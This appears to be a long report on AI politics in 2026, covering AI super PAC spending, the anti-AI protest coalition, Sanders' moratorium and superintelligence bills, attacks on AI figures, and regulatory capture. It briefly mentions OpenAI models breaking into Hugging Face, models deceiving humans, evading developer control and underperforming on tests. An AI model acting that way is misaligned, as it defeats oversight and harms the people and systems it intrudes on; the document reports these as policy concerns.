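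The two camps may disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they also have different commercial interests. A developer that already spends heavily on testing loses little from a law that makes everyone test, while its less careful rivals have to catch up. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many young companies, which would find it harder than a large developer to follow different rules in every state. Neither camp represents the whole industry. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave Public First's super PAC more than $2 million in one quarter, so some OpenAI employees were funding opponents of the company's president.

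Critics of Leading the Future say its donors are buying weak regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports the industry's reply that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies down and give China an advantage. That is a reasonable argument for one set of rules, but it doesn't address how strict they should be. If Leading the Future would accept a national law as demanding as the strictest state law, the critics would have to reconsider their claim.

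Critics of Public First similarly suggest that Anthropic wants policies that would benefit its own business, as Citation Needed's *Public First* reports. The state safety laws apply to the largest developers, so Anthropic is asking for rules that bind itself, but such a law can still help the company if it burdens rivals more. Support for a rule that burdens Anthropic more than its competitors would be a stronger sign of sincerity. Even then, a donor's motives don't determine whether the policies it supports are good.

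The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both camps as "Big AI" and counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups. It argues that this much money drowns out ordinary voters. The two camps partly cancelled each other out in the Bores race, which weakens the claim that one industry dictates policy. The Center still has a point about which issues get debated, because two sets of AI donors are likely to argue about what divides them, and people worried about their jobs or electricity bills may have nobody with comparable money on their side.

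### What the results say about the power of money

Leading the Future's candidates did badly in close races, but 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans, who received about 64% of the money it spent supporting candidates. Stan reports that in Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas. Suppose the advertising gained Graham two percentage points and the national swing lost her eight. She would lose even though the advertising had helped her. As with the "AI boosters" who lost House seats, separating the two effects would require a comparison, in this case with similar candidates who received no AI money.

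Success rates can mislead in the other direction, because donors can choose candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed success in 92% of its 2026 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A safe candidate's win doesn't show whether the money won votes, though the spending may still benefit the donor if the winner feels grateful.

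Leading the Future followed the same strategy after June. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. PaidForPolitics calculates that, in general-election races with a declared winner, 69% of the money from the network's two older arms went to the winning side. Including Building the Future's $2.5 million for Graham reduces the share to about 50%, a weak result for a network that mostly chose safe seats. Public First's share was 77%, but on only $1.1 million.

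Spending in primaries makes sense because advertising has more room to change minds when all the candidates belong to the same party. In general elections, most voters already know which party they prefer. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom Americans vote for in those elections was zero.

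The effect on sitting legislators may matter more than any single election result. A group that spends $8 million against one author of an AI law also warns everyone who might write the next one. Before the primary, Transformer predicted that a defeat for Bores would make other Democrats more fearful of AI regulation. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns of that size. The threat is strongest against the first few legislators to push for a strict law, and a large coalition can mostly ignore it. If four legislators lead the push, each has about a 50% chance of becoming a target, compared with about 2% if 100 do.

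This kind of deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. The Bores campaign also drew more public attention to AI, which in Culpepper's theory hurts business interests. Bot Mutiny quotes Bores telling The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Public First Action's organisers credited the backlash for their fundraising, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

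His defeat did not deter Congress from taking up the subject either, since the FRONTIER Act and the Senate negotiators' stricter draft both came after it. But the Senate draft would override state AI laws, which is what Leading the Future wanted most. The White House and OpenAI also wanted the override, so the campaign money may have had nothing to do with its inclusion.

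## Mass movements and coalitions against AI development

A movement begins when many people, most of them unpaid, act together in public for a shared demand. This differs from public opinion, since a poll can show that most people want AI regulated even if none of them has ever acted on it. A movement's organisers have less control than the leaders of a super PAC, because anyone can turn up to a protest or claim to support the cause.

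Movements put pressure on politicians by showing them how many voters might act. The sociologist Charles Tilly listed four things a movement has to display: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Campaigners against AI in 2026 had numbers, and some were very committed, but they had much less unity.

### The coalition of 2026

Opponents of data centres achieved the most. By March, more than 100 American communities had imposed moratoriums and 12 states were considering one, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Unions wanted protection for jobs, and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, held a conference on how AI would affect work. Child-safety groups wanted limits on chatbots after several teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves. Artists objected to companies copying their work, and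 Hollywood writers had already gone on strike over AI clauses in their contracts.

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction were a small part of this coalition. Their best-known group, PauseAI, wants an international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. Its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, report in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the group has a presence in more than 15 countries and has spent under $600,000 since 2023. They describe a London march with 300 participants as the largest AI safety protest so far.

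Many of the others fit what jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) calls AI populism, the view that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on an unwilling public. Telling them that chatbots are useful does little to win them over, because they object to who is in charge and who will lose out.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate groups can use very different tactics because they share one goal, to slow and reverse warming. The AI coalition has no such shared goal. If a town keeps out a data centre and the company builds it in the next state, the town has got what it wanted, but the extinction risk that worries others in the coalition is unchanged.

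### Should anyone build an AI safety movement?

In September 2025, before AI populism took off, the policy writer Anton Leicht urged funders and AI safety organisations not to build a popular movement. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* rests on six premises, and events in 2026 have supported some better than others.

He first argues that, to recruit people, organisers would have to simplify the complicated arguments about losing control of AI and draw on other grievances, such as lost jobs or distrust of technology companies. PauseAI's leaders answer that people join movements more through friends than through arguments. They cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who dropped out mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience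 of organising. But because McAdam studied people who already believed, his results offer little evidence about how to persuade those who don't.

Leicht also argues that useful AI policies change too fast for a movement to follow. If campaigners had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, their demand would now be unworkable. He contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which had a single goal and could not transfer its support to another cause afterwards. PauseAI replies that a movement needs one clear demand, and that it would back a better policy than a pause if it found one. Its members might not agree to the switch, but the British example is less discouraging than Leicht suggests. Many Leave voters have since regrouped behind Nigel Farage's Reform UK over immigration, which shows that movements can change their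 demands, though experts may not like the new ones.

The third premise is that nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Road-safety campaigners could count deaths, so they knew when to move on from seat belts to speed limits. AI safety campaigners might celebrate when a company withholds a dangerous model from the public, even if the company keeps using it internally with less outside scrutiny. PauseAI has no real answer to this problem. Campaigners could count incidents such as the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, but a fall in the count might only mean that companies had stopped reporting them.

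Leicht then predicts that more popular causes would take over the movement. PauseAI makes its national chapters sign a charter and can revoke their right to use its name. These rules protect PauseAI itself but give it no say over what senators, unions or data-centre campaigners ask for.

Leicht's fifth premise concerns astroturfing, or passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous one. Politicians treat each active supporter as a sign of many silent ones. For example, a legislator who assumes that every unprompted letter stands for 50 voters would take 1,000 letters to represent 50,000. If the legislator learned that a funded group had prompted the letters, and lowered the assumption to 5 voters per letter, the estimate would fall to 5,000. Leicht thinks the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed the anger was genuine. He fears that paid organising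 would make them doubt even the letters that people would have written anyway.

Some evidence suggests that it matters who backs a coalition. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that several child-safety groups left a coalition when they realised that OpenAI was funding it. Da Rui and Fournes reply that representatives look at how many people write to them and how much effort those people made. They also describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them at a conference but asked for more public support. Staying silent therefore also has a downside, because politicians can read it as indifference.

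Finally, Leicht worries that protesters would damage the reputation of AI safety experts, whose credibility he counts as one of the field's two main assets. But their credibility has won them few lasting gains. President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order on AI that safety advocates had helped to shape. California's SB 1047 would have required little more from the largest developers than safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut a model down, yet the companies fought it and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that betting on "technocratic solutions with teeth" was optimistic, if not naive, and that populism may be the only way to get extinction risks considered at all.

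These replies make a good case that experts need public support, but a weaker one that a movement would support what the experts want. Leicht would prefer narrow groups that each represent one constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder to capture and harder to dismiss as a front for AI safety donors. But a youth group or an artists' union has little reason of its own to demand limits on training, so this approach could produce many AI laws without the limits that safety advocates care about most.

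### Which warnings make people act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which concerns about AI are most likely to mobilise people. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling while thinking about actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Respondents saw each message about three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

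Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, whose scores varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health average, which shows how much a theme's score can depend on the wording of three sentences.

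The scores are also relative, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The researchers did not check whether anyone went on to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Existential risk could have the opposite pattern, appealing little to most people but strongly motivating a few. Average scores would miss these few very committed people, even though a movement can do a lot with them.

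Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement focused narrowly on catastrophic risk would probably fail, but they want a broader one. Anger over chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and liability, which would also help against larger dangers. They concede that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and communications, so they have a professional interest in the idea that better messages can solve the problem.

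### The data-centre moratorium

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill meant to put most of the coalition's demands into one law. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would halt all construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or server racks with very high power use.

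The halt would last until Congress had passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and had expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release and ensure that workers share in the gains. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies, and would have to create union jobs and win the consent of nearby communities. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

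Because the halt ends only when every condition is met, Congress could not end it by satisfying only the unions or only the safety advocates. This would solve the coalition problem only while the moratorium stayed in force, and any later Congress could repeal it with an ordinary law. The conditions would therefore last only as long as the coalition had the votes to defend them. Bundling the demands also unites their opponents, since a senator who would accept safety testing might still vote against the bill over its union rules.

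Sanders argued that a few billionaires should not decide the future of humanity, while Ocasio-Cortez talked about government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. Hashim took this difference as a sign that extinction is a "very junior partner" in the coalition, and he asked whether concern about it would survive once she succeeded Sanders as leader of the populist left. He also criticised the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective" and for offering no route to an international treaty.

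The bill has a more basic weakness for people worried about extinction, because companies could keep training and using more capable models in their existing data centres. It would slow the growth of computing power, and probably AI progress too, but it would not stop any particular model. Residents fighting a new data centre, however, would immediately get what they want.

### The superintelligence ban

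In September, Sanders became the first prominent US politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, written with Representative Greg Casar, is mostly about losing control of AI. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

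The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before deploying systems to the public. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

| | Data-centre moratorium | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | New and upgraded AI data centres | Superintelligence and advanced AI development |
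| Ends when | Congress meets every condition | The department sets rules (pause); never (ban) |
| For people who fear extinction | Approval before release | Nearly the whole bill |
| For workers | Shared gains, union jobs | No main provision |
| For neighbours | Consent, no rise in bills | No main provision |

The bill's supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, both quoted in Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar told reporters that letting companies set their own limits "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

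Critics focused on how much the bill would ban. Besides superintelligence, it would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans or to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the bill would make it a crime to possess models that companies already use. This is a serious drafting problem unless the sponsors want to ban those models.

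Even people who want strong regulation had doubts about the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who called for an AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023, opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He could see a case for a temporary pause, but he thought a permanent ban by the United States alone would leave the country behind. He also thought the bill neglected harms AI is already causing. He preferred a rule letting companies build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them.

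The bill counts against Hashim's prediction, at least for now. Safety was its main subject, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so the concern had spread beyond Sanders. Leicht's worry about rigid demands also looks too strong here. By November, Casar was proposing a "skinny bill" covering only AI that builds better AI, and he thought some Republicans might support it. But while Casar can change his position quickly, a movement that has spent months demanding a ban on superintelligence might see the narrower bill as a betrayal.

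Both bills came from the left, which could turn AI safety into a partisan issue. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht argued that fear of unemployment would push Democrats more than Republicans towards anti-AI populism, because Democratic voters hold more of the exposed office jobs and Republicans govern alongside the technology companies. PauseAI US, which is separate from PauseAI, wants to avoid the polarisation that overtook climate policy. The populist right did much to defeat the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which shows that this is possible.

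### The attacks of 2026

In the spring of 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Within days, two other people shot at his door. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Around the same time, Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre, woke to 13 gunshots and found a note on his doorstep that read "NO DATA CENTERS".

According to jasmi.news, the 20-year-old who threw the Molotov cocktail had joined a PauseAI chat server and written online about extinction risk. That does not establish his motive or make the group responsible. PauseAI forbids violence and says it will publicly cut ties with anyone who advocates it. Most prominent people in AI safety, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attacks on him, though reactions on Instagram were much less sympathetic.

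Research on other movements suggests that violence usually reduces support for the cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by around two percentage points. He isolated the effect of violence by using rainfall in April 1968, which kept people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, as news coverage turned from civil rights to public order.

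A moderate group can benefit from the presence of a more extreme one. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran experiments on climate and animal-rights activism for *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). People supported a moderate group more after reading that a separate group used tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Rogers sees a similar effect in Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the group, but other campaigners found it easier to be heard on insulation.

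The effect depends on people being able to tell the groups apart, and Leicht doubted they would do so with AI safety. Few voters could say how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, a more confrontational group, and the distinction is harder to draw when a suspect had joined PauseAI's own server. Riots and roadblocks are also different from shooting at someone's home, so neither body of research measures the political damage from attacks like these. The attacks may have lost opponents of data centres some votes, but evidently not enough to make their position a losing one, since they won major elections about seven months later.

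## Regulatory capture and how to tell it from legitimate influence

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated group steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Unlike voters, donors and protesters, who apply pressure from outside, the companies that a rule governs are often consulted while officials write it, and can use that access to bend the rule in their favour. People on every side of the AI debate accuse their opponents of capture, often on weak evidence.

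### From Stigler to a stricter test

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as a product that industries try to obtain from the state, because only the state can force people to do things. He argued that an industry would rather have rules that keep new firms out than a subsidy, because new firms would enter to share the subsidy. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

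In one test, Stigler examined American limits on the weight of lorries. They were stricter in states with short railway freight routes, where lorries competed most with trains, and he inferred that the railways had influenced the limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, mention an innocent explanation. Sparsely populated states tend to have long railway routes, and heavy lorries endanger fewer people there, so a government that cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

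Stigler thought researchers could work out the purpose of a regulation from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. In their definition, capture happens when regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges capture should therefore show three things:

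1. what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that evidence or argument could prove them wrong;
2. that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about, and that its action plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Suppose a regulator plans to test every frontier model for 90 days. A developer shows that the last 60 days find nothing new, and the regulator cuts the test to 30. The developer got what it wanted by persuasion and the public lost nothing, so this isn't capture. If the developer's engineers then help write the shorter test, they are sharing expertise. If parliament chooses 30 days because voters want new models sooner, the people who wanted 90 have lost a vote. Now suppose the developer knew that the last 60 days often reveal serious faults, hid those results and talked the regulator into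 a 30-day test. That would be capture, at least if the short test became normal practice.

Defining the public interest is usually the hardest part of identifying capture. Engstrom (2013) points out that any claim of capture depends on a difficult judgement about what policy would otherwise have been. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring regulation against the aims of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This gives an agency's critics a definite standard for judging its decisions. But it cannot detect capture of the legislature, and it helps little with frontier AI in the United States, where Congress has not passed a statute regulating it.

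Even the standard example of capture falls slightly short of the test. The US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and in 40 years it never approved a new major carrier, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). Carpenter and Moss think this case probably comes closest to meeting all three conditions, yet they still find it hard to prove that airlines caused the board's behaviour. They accept that a test this strict will miss some real capture. The test is therefore better for judging accusations than for deciding whether to take precautions, which governments may reasonably do on weaker evidence.

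Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule would be worth $100 million a year to the public after costs. If lobbying cuts that to $60 million, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak, because the public is still better off with the rule. If lobbying turns the benefit into a loss of $20 million, the capture is strong, and the government should scrap or replace the rule. Capture can reduce regulation as well as add to it. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, companies get rules weakened or left unenforced.

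### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how the industry was influencing American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans in government, research and advocacy, and did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts named 14 goals that regulation should serve, which shows how hard the first part of the test is to apply to AI.

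Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Companies warned that regulation would make America lose an AI race with China. They also published their own safety policies, which some experts expected to become the starting point for legislation. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews.

Nine brought up companies' control of information. OpenAI, for example, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A related worry is that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government notices about AI (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. This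 suggests that companies are unlikely to capture regulators this way through public comments alone, though they can also give officials information in private.

Companies can also offer officials jobs. Two of the experts independently cited the example of Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU AI Act. Experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024, but several expected more of them once AI was regulated, because companies would want to hire the people who had written the rules.

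Industry influence on academic research came up in ten interviews. Universities often cannot afford the computing power to study large models, so researchers depend on companies for it. A company can also influence research without changing anyone's conclusions, by funding people who already agree with it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues point out in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that technology companies sponsor the main conferences on AI ethics. Their paper and the one by Wei and colleagues both appeared at conferences they list as sponsored, so sponsorship has evidently not silenced critics.

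A shared outlook is the hardest channel to study. In seven interviews, experts mentioned status, for example when officials defer to engineers or want to be close to a famous chief executive. None of the experts thought that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, though some scholars believe this happened in finance. Carpenter and Moss would count a shared outlook as capture only if companies had deliberately created it and the public had lost as a result.

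Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured US policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and the possibility that companies would use regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews. One expert thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

The experts treated donations as an important channel of influence in only four interviews, two years before AI super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms. Nobody was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI at the time, so the experts had little to say about capture of enforcement, which is now an open question in the EU.

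More recently, Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much of it occurs. One of their two most common categories covers alleged breaches and disputed readings of existing laws, such as copyright. Breaking a law may do a great deal of harm, but it isn't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

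### Excluding rivals

By the autumn of 2026, the accusation that only three interviews had raised had become widespread. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports critics' view that both companies partly wanted to protect themselves from smaller rivals. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned that such rules could create an oligopoly. He would presumably profit from that oligopoly, which makes his criticism more credible, though he has other technology interests, including Palantir, which he co-founded.

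A rule can help large companies even if most of its supporters are sincere. Economists call an alliance of sincere and self-interested supporters "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profited from the bans. R Street, a US free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI. In its analogy, safety campaigners would be the Baptists, who persuade lawmakers that a problem is serious, and large developers would be the bootleggers, who shape the details of the rules to raise their rivals' costs.

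The advantage to large companies does not prove capture, however. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of US drug approval. Large firms can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones, but the requirement may be good for public health. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

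A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 is a good example for applying the three-part test. It would create a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which stops rivals from colluding, so that AI developers could share information about threats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse, and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to form a cartel.

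If the public interest is to stop attacks quickly while keeping competition strong, an exemption confined to threat information serves it, unless companies use their meetings to agree on prices or release dates, or to shut out smaller developers. The exemption was still only a proposal in late September, so they cannot yet have done so under it. The public statements by Amodei and OpenAI came two months after the bill, so they did not prompt it. Earlier private lobbying may have, and records of who helped draft the bill would be much better evidence of the companies' role than their motives are. For now, the accusation describes a risk, which Congress could reduce by opening the exchange of information to every developer.

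### Escaping the rules

The opposite accusation is that companies talk about innovation to avoid regulation that the public needs. Birhane and colleagues found that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the arguments that most often accompanied attempts at capture. They give the example of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Industry took part in the drafting, and Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts weakened until protections for human rights became optional.

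This accusation is stronger than the one about the antitrust exemption. The AI Act names the protection of fundamental rights as one of its purposes, so the public interest at stake is definite. Making the protections optional moved the code away from that purpose, although the act itself still requires makers of the most advanced models to deal with threats to fundamental rights. But companies' presence during the drafting does not show that they caused the change. European politicians had their own reasons for wanting lighter rules, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had called for deregulation. To establish capture, someone would have to trace particular deletions to particular company requests and show that the drafters would probably not have made those deletions otherwise.

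Companies can also be accused of using safety rules to escape regulation. Anthropic's draft federal AI bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

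Anthropic's draft bill relies on independent evaluators, whom developers may pay as long as the payment does not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 proposal for private regulators, acknowledges that such firms might help their customers cheat. The payment condition only partly addresses this risk, because a developer that gets a harsh report could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

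In this case, the company's action is the easiest part to prove, since Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. But no policy has changed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected. People disagree about whether the limits would harm the public. A high threshold could leave a dangerous model on sale, but it could also stop a president from blocking a safe one to punish its maker.

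### Why frontier AI is prone to capture

The few companies developing frontier AI can organise far more easily than the public, as Olson's theory predicts. Their small number also makes their claims harder to check. A bank regulator can compare hundreds of banks, but an AI regulator that doubts one developer's claims can consult only a few others with similar knowledge, all of them that developer's rivals. The regulator also has to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the companies, which can usually pay more.

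Much of the relevant knowledge, including internal test results and training details, never leaves these companies. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that officials cannot keep up with fast-moving technology and therefore turn for guidance to the industry they are supposed to regulate. He would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm, than write new rules for AI. That would give companies fewer rules to capture. But if they had lobbied to prevent rules the public needed, the absence of those rules would itself be a result of corrosive capture.

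Cutting regulators off from the industry would be a mistake, because they need its knowledge. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. In the formal model in *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017), making regulators completely immune to influence is generally not the best arrangement, because companies produce more information when it might change a regulator's mind.

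In a simple example, a developer can run a $5 million safety test before seeking approval for a model worth $100 million to it, and the test has a 60% chance of good results. If the regulator would make the same decision whatever the results, the developer gains nothing from the test. But if the regulator will approve the model with good results and refuse it without them, the test is worth $60 million to the developer on average, so the developer will pay for it. The best regulator here is sceptical at first but open to evidence. The example assumes that the regulator can tell a good test from one that makes the model look safer than it is, which takes expertise of its own.

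### Different routes to elected and expert bodies

Stigler hardly distinguished between legislators and regulators, but companies influence them in different ways. Legislators need campaign money and help with research and drafting, which companies can supply. If the industry shapes a statute, even an honest agency has to apply it. Expert regulators do not run for office, but they rely on companies for information, may hope to work for them later and spend years dealing with the same people.

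In 1892, the American lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. He predicted that the commission would gradually adopt the railways' point of view while satisfying the public's demand for supervision. Later writers often cited his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction.

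Elections provide some protection against capture, because voters can remove legislators who give an industry too much. Carpenter and Moss therefore think deregulation by elected lawmakers is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency on its own initiative. But this protection depends on voters paying attention, and very few Americans voted mainly on AI in 2026.

Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies among those whose livelihoods AI threatens. They could press an expert agency to restrict useful systems, and many of them are also well placed to press Congress. Evidence that either body is vulnerable to capture is a poor reason to move its decisions to the other without checking how the same groups would influence them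 there. For example, if Congress rather than an agency decided whether models could be released, a developer would have less influence through officials' hopes of a job with it and more through campaign money.

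## The case for leaving decisions to experts

Companies can influence elected and expert bodies alike, so the choice between them depends largely on which would decide better. The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, argued in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997) that Americans should let unelected experts decide more. They already trusted the Federal Reserve with interest rates, he pointed out, because monetary policy is technical, needs patience and hurts before it helps. He thought the same was true of much tax policy. Applied to frontier AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

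1. Good decisions about frontier models require knowledge that few people have.
2. Elected officials pander, which means they choose what voters now believe is right over what they themselves know to be right.
3. Elected officials cannot credibly commit to a policy whose costs come first and whose benefits come later.
4. Some decisions are too urgent or too secret for open debate.
5. Experts whom politicians cannot dismiss or instruct would therefore decide better.

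The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that insulated experts would want what the public wants. Someone who accepts all four premises can still reject the conclusion if they expect companies to capture the experts.

### What experts know and where they disagree

Voters can't tell from a news report whether a model can break into a hospital's computers. Someone has to design a test, run it and notice if the model is performing below its real ability, and few people have the skills to do this. Experts are most reliable when they measure what models can do now. METR, an independent evaluator, times skilled people on software tasks, then works out the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate.

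Experts are much less sure about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Respondents forecast when a commercial AI system would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

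That 26-year range shows how unsure a typical expert is. The experts also disagree with one another. Among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier, 53% thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely resemble that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity, while the rest thought a bigger or smaller impact more likely. In the full panel, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years.

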